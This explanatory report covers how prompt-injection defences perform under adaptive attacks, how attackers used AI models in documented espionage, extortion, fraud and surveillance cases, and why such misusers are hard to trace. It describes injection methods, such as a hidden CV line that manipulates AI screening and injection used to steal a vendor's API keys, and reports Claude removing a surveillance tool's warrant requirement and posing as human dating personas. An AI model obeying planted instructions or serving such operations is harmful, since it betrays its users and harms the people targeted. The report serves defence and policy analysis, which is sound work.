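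How well a defence appears to work depends heavily on how it is tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's limits. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence and revised after each failure, with plenty of computing power. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

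Training models to resist injection failed as badly as the other defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, let through 2% of the attacks on a standard list but 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four detectors missed more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, missed 71%. Nasr and colleagues let their automated attack see each detector's confidence score, which real attackers often cannot do. But they also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who had only limited feedback. On a selected set of tasks, the participants together beat every defence, while the automated attack succeeded on 69% of the same tasks.

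Training on more examples of attacks may not help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November on research in which doing so left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks can consist mostly of one attack in different words, so its size is a poor measure of how many weaknesses it covers.

Detectors also block legitimate work. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test that generates new attacks for each defence, tried the detector PIGuard with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. It stopped every attack in a fixed set, which had succeeded less than 10% of the time without a detector, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. *PISmith* (2026) tested seven defences on a small open-weight model and found that each was either easy to beat or made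 the model much less useful.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. David C advises being wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

### What a small failure rate adds up to

The newest models resist prompt injection much better than the ones in most of these studies. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

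A low rate can still be too high if the attacker can keep trying. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate, which Anthropic's defences had achieved against an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk. The arithmetic bears this out. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

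1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, 63% in a hundred, and 95% in three hundred. If defenders cut the chance per try to 0.1%, the attacker needs a thousand tries to reach 63%, but a thousand emails cost almost nothing to send.

Real tries are not independent, and published figures show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from November 2025. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operating a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards. The last column applies the formula to the single-try success rate.

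| Model | One try | Number of tries | Reported success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |

The reported figures are lower than the formula predicts because some tasks are easier to attack than others. If half of all tasks give the attacker a 2% chance per try and the other half give none, the average chance is 1%. A hundred tries would succeed at least once on 87% of the first half and never on the second, or about 43% overall, while the formula would predict 63% from the average. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger from an attacker who repeats the same few attacks, since retrying an attack that has already failed is often useless.

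A success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks understates the danger from an adaptive attacker, who uses each failure to choose the next attempt and so becomes more likely to succeed as the tries go on. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes an outside firm's test, commissioned by Anthropic, of the automatic safety check in its programming agent, Claude Code. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that agent and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, in a small number of runs.

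Even without a clever opponent, a test in which every attack fails does not show that the true success rate is zero. If the rate were 2.3%, 129 attacks in a row would still fail about one time in twenty. Repeating the same scenario ten times adds little information beyond the first attempt, so the commissioned test's 720 attempts were closer to 72 independent ones, and by the same standard it could not exclude true rates up to 4%. Rehberger's result was far outside that range because the calculation covers only attacks like those in the test.

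The success rate of prompt injection also depends on the type of task. Attacks on Opus 4.6 often succeeded when it operated a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. A single success rate for a model is therefore a poor guide for a deployer whose system gives the model different tools.

Companies can also try to limit the number of attempts. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls in the logs may give early warning. But an attacker can rent the same model and practise on a private copy of the victim's set-up, so the victim would see only the final version. If that version goes on a public web page, it reaches every assistant that reads the page. Assistants built on the same model will probably share the weakness, so an attack that works on one may work on many.

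### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The alternative is to accept that a model will sometimes follow injected instructions and to limit what can happen as a result. Designs that take this approach enforce the limits with ordinary code, which works the same way however persuasive the injected text is. They extend two security principles from older systems, least privilege and isolation, to the flow of information through a model.

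The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, it builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) sets out the mechanism in more detail. At the wholesaler, it could handle the request "Pay the latest invoice from our mixer supplier" like this:

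1. The planning model sees the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the amount and the account number, and pay that amount into that account.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the plan. It gives the invoice to the second model, which has no tools and can only fill in the two fields.
3. The interpreter stores both values with tags that record where they came from.
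4. Before it calls the payment tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the wholesaler's policy. The policy might accept an amount from an email but insist that the account number come from the firm's own records.

As with an assistant split into a mail reader and a payer, the hidden line can at most supply a false account number, which the policy rejects. It can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and its tags are a version of the repair for Hardy's compiler. Developers can't apply that repair inside the model, but they can apply it to the values that enter and leave it.

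The guarantee is only as good as the policy. If the wholesaler forgets to write a rule about account numbers, the false number goes through. Brodt and colleagues mention an attack on a Salesforce product, which allowed data to be sent only to approved web domains. The registration of one approved domain had lapsed, so anyone could buy the domain for $5.

In tests, such designs reduce successful attacks but make agents considerably less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove suspected injections. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against written permission rules. In the table, "tasks completed" is the share of legitimate tasks the agent finished under attack.

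| Defence and setting | Source | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor, GPT-4o mini | *The Devil is in the Context* | 45%, 12.5% | 70%, 75% |
| CaMeL, GPT-4o mini | *The Devil is in the Context* | 45%, 5% | 70%, 32.5% |
| CaMeL, a Llama model | *The Devil is in the Context* | 25%, 2.5% | 35%, 25% |
| Progent, Slack tasks | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | 58%, 10.8% | 47.5%, 20.8% |

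On these figures PromptArmor looks like the better choice, since it stopped most attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. But the attacks were not adapted to it, and similar filters have done badly against attacks that were. Progent was tested against an adaptive attack, which succeeded on 4.2% of the Slack tasks and 2.6% of all tasks, less often than the standard attack. The Progent paper warns that this may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The CaMeL figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about forty test cases, so a 5% success rate would mean two successful attacks. An attack can also succeed without breaking CaMeL's rules, by changing a value that the policy lets an outsider supply.

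The drop in completed tasks is harder to dismiss. Progent also cut the share of completed office tasks from 56.3% to 28.5% and needed about fifteen times as many model calls, although no attack had succeeded on those tasks without it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the drop under CaMeL as comparatively modest, which is hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-4o mini. That is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might show a smaller drop, because weak models have difficulty writing a whole plan in advance.

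Some of the loss comes from the design. An employee might say, "Read this customer's email and do whatever she needs." The right steps depend on the email, which the planning model isn't allowed to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, notes that some make such tasks impossible and others require a person to approve each step, so the agent is no longer automatic. Thirty-three of the 41 also use extra computing power.

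Deployers can reduce the conflict by giving agents narrower tasks. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of banking tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action most open and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. An instruction to pay a named supplier a stated sum leaves few choices for planted text to influence, and a fixed plan also handles such instructions well.

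These designs help the recruiter much less. CaMeL would stop the hidden line in the CV from sending an email or opening another candidate's file. But the candidate wants only a higher score, and producing that score is the second model's job. CaMeL would tag the score as coming from the CV, but it would tag every candidate's score that way. If the recruiter uses the scores to decide which CVs to read first, the hidden line gets the candidate's CV read sooner, by a person who may notice the trick. If the scores alone decide who gets an interview, the hidden line may be enough to get one.

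## How do malicious actors use AI, and what does it add?

Many criminals and spies open an account, or use a stolen one, and ask a model for help, whereas an attacker who relies on prompt injection has to trick somebody else's AI system. The cases AI companies have published mostly involve familiar activities, such as writing malware, stealing data, running romance scams and watching dissidents, done faster and with fewer people. How much additional harm results is harder to establish, because nobody can observe what the same people would have done without AI.

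### A year of banned accounts

The broadest dataset comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated checks and human investigators had identified them. These are only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because the company knew enough about what their users had done.

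The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that security teams use as a shared vocabulary. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are aims such as entering a network or avoiding detection, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. They recorded 13,873 observations across the accounts, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

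Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Between the first and second halves of the year, use of AI to find valid accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

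Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts.

| Part | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how easily the interface allows automation |
| Impact | 30 | The actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

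The total determines whether an account is classed as low, medium, high or critical. The share of accounts classed as medium or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The scores call for caution for other reasons too. Guru and colleagues do not state the score at which medium risk begins. Since between a third and just over half of the accounts were above that threshold, it must lie near the middle of the range, where a modest rise in the average can move many accounts above it. A better model can also raise the "vulnerability" score when its user's plans have not changed. The overall score does not measure damage. Guru and colleagues add its three parts instead of multiplying them, so somebody who has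 built working malware still scores highly when there is no known victim. They say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The study is more convincing when it argues that an attacker's methods now reveal little about their skill. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Its operators had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out one stage of an attack after another, with people stepping in at a few key moments. This set them apart from other users, but MITRE's catalogue of techniques has no entry for it.

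### Three operations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes individual operations in more detail. It uses "uplift" to mean "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and covers uplift in speed, scale and depth (roughly, how far an attacker gets into each target). It describes these gains in words and does not score each case. The GTG numbers are Anthropic's own labels for groups.

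GTG-20006 is an espionage group whose targets and methods fit those of the Russian state. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators chose the targets and wrote and revised standing instructions for their AI agents. The agents built malware and phishing sites, tested the malware against security products, and rewrote it until it went undetected. Claude also ran commands on victims' systems under the operators' direction and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

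The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took mail from at least eight organisations, stole the development software for a drone's vision system, and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. According to Anthropic, the main advantage of using AI is speed. Defenders used to slow such groups down by learning to recognise their malware, but a group that can rewrite its malware automatically may now stay ahead of them, "at least in theory". Anthropic does not say how long a rewrite took, with or without AI.

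GTG-50014 covers several people Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They gave Claude general goals, such as retrieving data with a stolen login, and often did not understand the victim's systems. Claude explored the systems and wrote and ran programs, repeating these steps until it finished.

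One technology provider lost over a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which give access to an account without a password, from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In a different break-in, attackers used one stolen developer credential to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic judges that AI has increased the scale and severity of an existing criminal trade, partly because unusual or obscure systems no longer slow intruders down.

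The members of GTG-10007 spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates in computer engineering, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. The group set Claude to look for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock, write programs to exploit them, and test those programs on copies of the products in its own lab. In one month, one such process produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. The group confirmed several flaws in one security product, but Anthropic does not say how many of the possible zero-days were real.

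GTG-10007 targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems, and took citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. The operators mostly developed the system, read its results and took part in break-ins. Anthropic concludes that Claude meaningfully sped up the search for flaws, and notes that some of the work continued while the operators were away.

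Press accounts can exaggerate such cases. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations and that two undergraduates ran the search for flaws. But Anthropic's figure of 20 includes organisations the Russians had only scouted or planned to attack, and the two students belonged to a larger team.

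People still chose the targets and decided how to profit from the results. Anthropic also warns against judging harm by how autonomously the AI acted, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### Fraud, surveillance and influence

The clearest example of AI increasing the scale of misuse is a fraud case. A China-based app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although most of the profiles were personas played by Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep sending messages. Real people were behind the other quarter of the profiles and handled tasks such as live video calls.

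Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. Someone typing two messages a minute for eight hours would send 960, so the studio would have needed about 175 people working every day to send as many. Anthropic doesn't report how much money the users lost. OpenAI has found people using AI in older forms of the same business. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, that combined romance fraud with fake investments and callers posing as police.

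In surveillance, models often replaced specialists. A consultant working alone used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Mali's security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. The platform runs on local computers with local models, so closing the consultant's account did not stop it.

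Anthropic also describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Another operator, who knew no Arabic, used Claude to approach people in Syria in the local dialect and offer them money for information about Uyghur fighters.

Influence operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Anthropic describes nine and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from category 1, for content confined to one community on one platform, to category 6. Anthropic places one operation in category 1, three in category 2, three in category 3 and one in category 4. The table shows one case from each of these four categories.

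| Operation | What Claude helped to produce | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts, written to look spontaneous | 1 |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | 2 |
| Fake news for rural voters in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | 3 |
| Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily material for an FM radio station | 4 |

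The French agency published thousands of articles that hardly anyone seems to have read, while the Russian operation could use an established radio station. The ninth case, which Anthropic did not rate, also relied on existing outlets, namely Russian state media.

A case from OpenAI supports this. In October 2026 the company placed a Russian operation in Latin America in category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Much of what their fake research centre published came from local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). AI makes propaganda cheap to produce, but in these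 cases it helped much less with reaching an audience.

### What other companies have found

Google has reported some of the strongest evidence that attackers use AI to find new flaws. In May 2026 it announced the first zero-day exploit (a program that takes advantage of such a flaw) that it believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with AI to using it on an "industrial scale". In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarised another edition, in which Google reported that both criminals and states were increasingly automating their attacks. By November, Google Threat Intelligence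 Group believed that the role of AI agents in such activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

OpenAI's earlier reports were more restrained. According to CyberScoop's account of the October 2025 report, attackers were using AI to improve established hacking methods and seldom to create new ones. Anthropic says that none of its own cases in 2026 depended on an entirely novel technique. These findings are compatible with the discovery of zero-days, since an unnoticed flaw can still be of a well-known type.

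OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models in one operation. The dating apps did this too, with one model for conversation, another for suggesting replies to the human workers and a third for pictures. Each provider therefore sees only part of the operation.

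Some confirmation comes from outside the AI companies' own logs. Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi, which GTG-20006 had used to reach travelling officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft's report makes it more certain that the attacks happened, but it does not establish how much Claude contributed to them.

The telecoms company Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches used 11 months of the Anthropic records behind the 832-account study, so the two are not independent sources. According to theCUBE Research, fewer than 2.5% of Verizon's observations of AI-assisted malware development involved less common techniques with few earlier examples. TechTarget applies the figure more broadly, to all AI-assisted actions. On either reading, attackers mostly used AI for things that other attackers already knew how to do.

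*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, estimated what those scores would mean for each factor in an attack, such as its chance of success. A simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty. The results show AI increasing the effectiveness, speed and reach of attacks, but they are forecasts based on these estimates, not measurements of actual attacks.

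### How much of the harm does AI add?

By Anthropic's definition, uplift is a difference:

uplift = harm with AI − harm without AI

Suppose a gang without AI attacks 40 companies a year and breaks into 5% of them, which is two. With AI it attacks 400 and breaks into 4%, which is sixteen. The uplift is fourteen break-ins, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed. The gang's AI provider might be able to count the sixteen break-ins, but it can only guess how many there would have been without AI. If rival gangs would have broken into six of the fourteen additional companies anyway, AI has added only eight victims to the total.

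Guessing what attackers would have done without AI matters most for groups that were already dangerous. ShinyHunters was known for large thefts, and Russian intelligence services were breaking into foreign governments long before they had language models. Counting everything these groups stole in 2026 as harm added by AI would overstate AI's contribution, perhaps by a lot.

Better evidence comes from people who lacked something important and got it from a model. The operator who approached people in Syria could not have written to them in Arabic without help. A lone French-speaking activist, using stolen API keys, broke into at least 14 of 42 political organisations and related targets in Europe. The activist also built a search engine of tens of millions of stolen records to expose people linked to a political movement. Translators and programmers could be hired before AI, however, so some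 of this harm might have happened without it. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Its judgement is informed by investigations of many attacks, but the company had no comparison group.

Anthropic sometimes judges that its models added little to what a user could already do. In one case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about risky experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weaker models, and the company estimated that those models helped mainly with clerical work.

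The choice of cases limits the conclusions further. Anthropic says that they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel that it found. The Mali platform proves that one person with a model can build a surveillance system for a whole country, but a collection of striking cases cannot show how often such things happen or whether they are becoming more common. The 832 accounts are a broader sample, but the need for detailed records may have skewed it towards heavy users.

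There is certainly more misuse than the companies have reported. Some of the Iranian propagandists repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution employed them and what their jobs were. More careful operators are harder to catch, and those who run open-weight models on their own machines don't appear in a provider's records at all. It is unclear whether the reported cases overstate or understate what AI adds, because the people the companies missed may gain more from it if they are more skilled than those who were caught, or less if they use weaker models.

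Even in a known case, the provider may learn little about the damage. Anthropic can see an influence operation being prepared but not what happens after it goes live. Some of the figures come from the wrongdoers, who have reasons to exaggerate. A platform for manipulating Malaysian politics recorded millions of views on its own dashboard, and Anthropic could not verify them. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing powerful and vigilant, although it published unflattering details, including a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions.

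Researchers could measure uplift more directly by having similar teams attack the same practice network and giving AI to a randomly chosen half of them. This would provide the missing comparison between attackers with and without AI, although volunteers in a laboratory differ from criminals who choose their own victims. Figures from victims would also help, such as the usual time between a break-in and the theft of data, if someone who does not sell AI models recorded them the same way every year.

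For now, there is much stronger evidence about the resources an attack takes than about the total harm. Anthropic itself thinks AI reduces the labour and skill that each campaign requires and leaves the potential profit about the same. If so, attackers can profitably target victims who used to be too small. For example, a skilled intruder may never have found the kitchen equipment wholesaler worth a week's work, but it could well be worth a few hours of an agent's time.

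## What makes misusers hard to identify and punish?

Misuse of AI often doesn't meet the first two conditions of accountability, which are an identifiable actor and a record of what the actor did. A provider can usually tell which account sent a harmful request, but the account may belong to somebody else or be under a false name, and a model running on the misuser's own computer requires no account. Even when investigators identify the misuser, that person may live outside the courts' jurisdiction. Most of the misusers that companies catch seem to face no penalty beyond losing an account, and public reports from 2025 and 2026 describe only a few arrests.

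### Stolen keys

An intruder who broke into a kitchen equipment wholesaler's systems could steal the API key that its software sends with every request to an AI provider. The key works for anyone who has a copy. If the thief uses it to have the model write malware, the provider's log shows the wholesaler's account and the wholesaler gets the bill. The first person the provider contacts will be an employee who knows nothing about the misuse.

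According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, a thief can sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide behind the owner's name. Many thefts don't require a break-in, because developers leave keys in public code, websites, chatbots and the installation files of phone apps, which criminals search automatically. Other keys come from infected computers. Brokers supply them to resellers, who offer cheap access to AI models and replace each key once it is used up.

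Some thieves use the stolen keys themselves. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective, stole a key in one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

GTG-50029, the lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations in the spring of 2026, ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The activist wrote a program that searched public software packages for keys, checked which ones worked and spread requests across them, so that the requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic. One theft yielded about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions. Claude helped with the attacks and the requests went through Anthropic's servers, so there was a detailed record of the campaign. But the keys on those requests identified their owners, who were also victims. Anthropic's report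 gives the activist's language and some technical traces, but no name.

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. The attacker took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The attacker then turned to the AI industry and used prompt injection to get an AI vendor's keys for several AI providers from the vendor's automated testing environment. The attacker's software automatically switched to those keys and continued the attack on the vendor, along with attacks on unrelated targets. In a further campaign, the same computers were used to try similar methods on roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attacker wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but never got it.

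Any provider whose key the attacker used would have seen what looked like the vendor attacking itself. But the attacker had used other keys before the theft, and those earlier requests may have helped investigators connect the two sets of activity.

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, sold what it advertised as discounted access to Claude, but it sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. This made two companies' records misleading. The provider of the substitute model received requests through the reseller and could not see who had written them. When somebody misused a stolen login, Anthropic's log recorded the activity under the customer's account. The customer could tell investigators about the group, but its members used aliases such as "kl1zy".

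These three accounts come from Anthropic, which stresses that the thieves took keys from its customers and never broke into its own systems. Other sources also report the trade. ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone was generating illicit content with its customers' keys, which had come from public websites.

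### Accounts in false names

A misuser can also open an account under a false identity, or pay somebody else to do it. Anthropic does not serve China, but proxy services there relay requests through thousands of accounts that they open with invented identities and fake or stolen credit cards. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used nearly 5,000 such accounts to collect Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic closed them, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. So even correctly linking an account to a proxy service may not identify the company that sent a particular request.

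Misusers are also hard to identify when a middleman relays their requests. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Moonshot AI secretly relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. This customer had no account with Anthropic, so the account behind the request led to Moonshot, and only the request's content gave any clue to who the customer was. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Beijing has rejected claims in a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms.

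Identity checks make false accounts harder to open, but criminals can get around them. GTG-50020 set up imitation websites that led victims through a genuine identity check with their own documents, then took over the verified session. internetcases' *Computer Crime* describes a May 2026 US ruling in a case unrelated to AI, where the defendants had got past identity checks with shell companies and forged government documents.

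AI also makes it easier to pose as someone else. CrowdStrike (2025), a security firm, reported that a North Korean group had infiltrated over 320 companies in twelve months by taking jobs as remote IT workers. The workers used AI to write their CVs and reportedly to disguise themselves in video interviews. Once hired, such a worker may use the employer's AI accounts. The provider can then trace the activity to a real company, but that company's staff records will list the worker under a false identity.

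### Models without a provider's log

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer does not need a stolen key or a false name, because no provider receives the requests. The South Korean security firm Genians found several signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has used or experimented with models run this way.

When misusers run a model locally, they may hold the only record of what it did. The surveillance platform that a consultant built for Mali's intelligence service uses local models, so the service that orders the platform's dossiers also holds any log of them. An outside investigator would need the service's cooperation, a leak or a seized computer to see that log.

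Investigators may still find evidence when there is no provider log. Victims keep their own logs, and attackers often rent servers from companies that have billing records. Agents may also save transcripts on the machine where they run. Investigators who obtain that machine may learn as much about the attack as a provider would have known, but they usually have to find the attacker's equipment first.

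### From a trace to a person

Attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026 left transcripts of this kind. Someone broke into at least five lenders and exposed data on about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank alone. According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed program that automates test break-ins, mainly with a DeepSeek model. The attacker also ran two other companies' models through Anthropic's Claude Code.

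CrowdStrike analysed some of these sessions. In one, the attacker had asked for a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at South China University of Technology and lived in Guangdong, China. But the attacker had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the researcher 19. The CV may describe the attacker, an acquaintance or an invented person. Police had also found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, but most of them hid the attacker's real location.

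Reuters' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and was probably after money. The investigators had some of the attacker's own words but could not identify who had written them. Such findings may be enough for a bank deciding which threats to prepare for, but a criminal court has to decide whether a particular person sent the commands, and many legal systems require proof beyond reasonable doubt.

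Investigators sometimes attribute an attack to a government without identifying anyone who took part. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes an operation detected that September to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such a finding can support a diplomatic protest or sanctions, but prosecutors need a specific defendant to charge. An attacker's language is an even weaker clue, since a Russian speaker may live in Germany or Israel, and a French speaker in any of dozens of countries.

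Even a suspect whose identity is confirmed may never stand trial. Russia's constitution and China's extradition law forbid extraditing the country's own citizens. Either country could prosecute the suspect itself, but it has little reason to if the suspect works for its security services or steals only from foreigners. Such a suspect is fairly safe as long as they avoid countries that would arrest them. Extradition would not help in the Malian case, because the consultant was working for the state whose police would normally investigate.

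### What happens after detection

A provider can close an account without proving anything in court, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic said it did so in each case in its September report. A ban takes effect immediately and may prevent further harm, but it is a weak punishment because the misuser loses no money beyond any unused credit and can often start again elsewhere. Anthropic found an influence operation in Kenya after OpenAI tipped it off about repeat offending on OpenAI's service. If the misuser has a stolen key, cancelling it also cuts off the owner's software until the owner installs a new one, while the thief moves on to another key.

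The developer of a free program can do even less. AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026) reports that ARTEX's developer stopped updating the program and withdrew it from open-source release because of the misuse. But people who had already downloaded ARTEX still had their copies.

A civil suit can go further than a ban. In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten unknown members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the network used customers' stolen credentials to gain access to AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making harmful images. Buyers used this access to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The court allowed Microsoft to seize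 a website central to the business.

The suit also helped Microsoft identify the defendants. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members of the network speculated about one another's identities, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Some members published the lawyers' personal details. In February, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. In its proposed amended complaint, Microsoft alleges that the defendant in Iran controlled a website, a collection of code and stolen keys that the network used. Investigators of the Korean bank attacks had no such link between a person and the tools of an attack.

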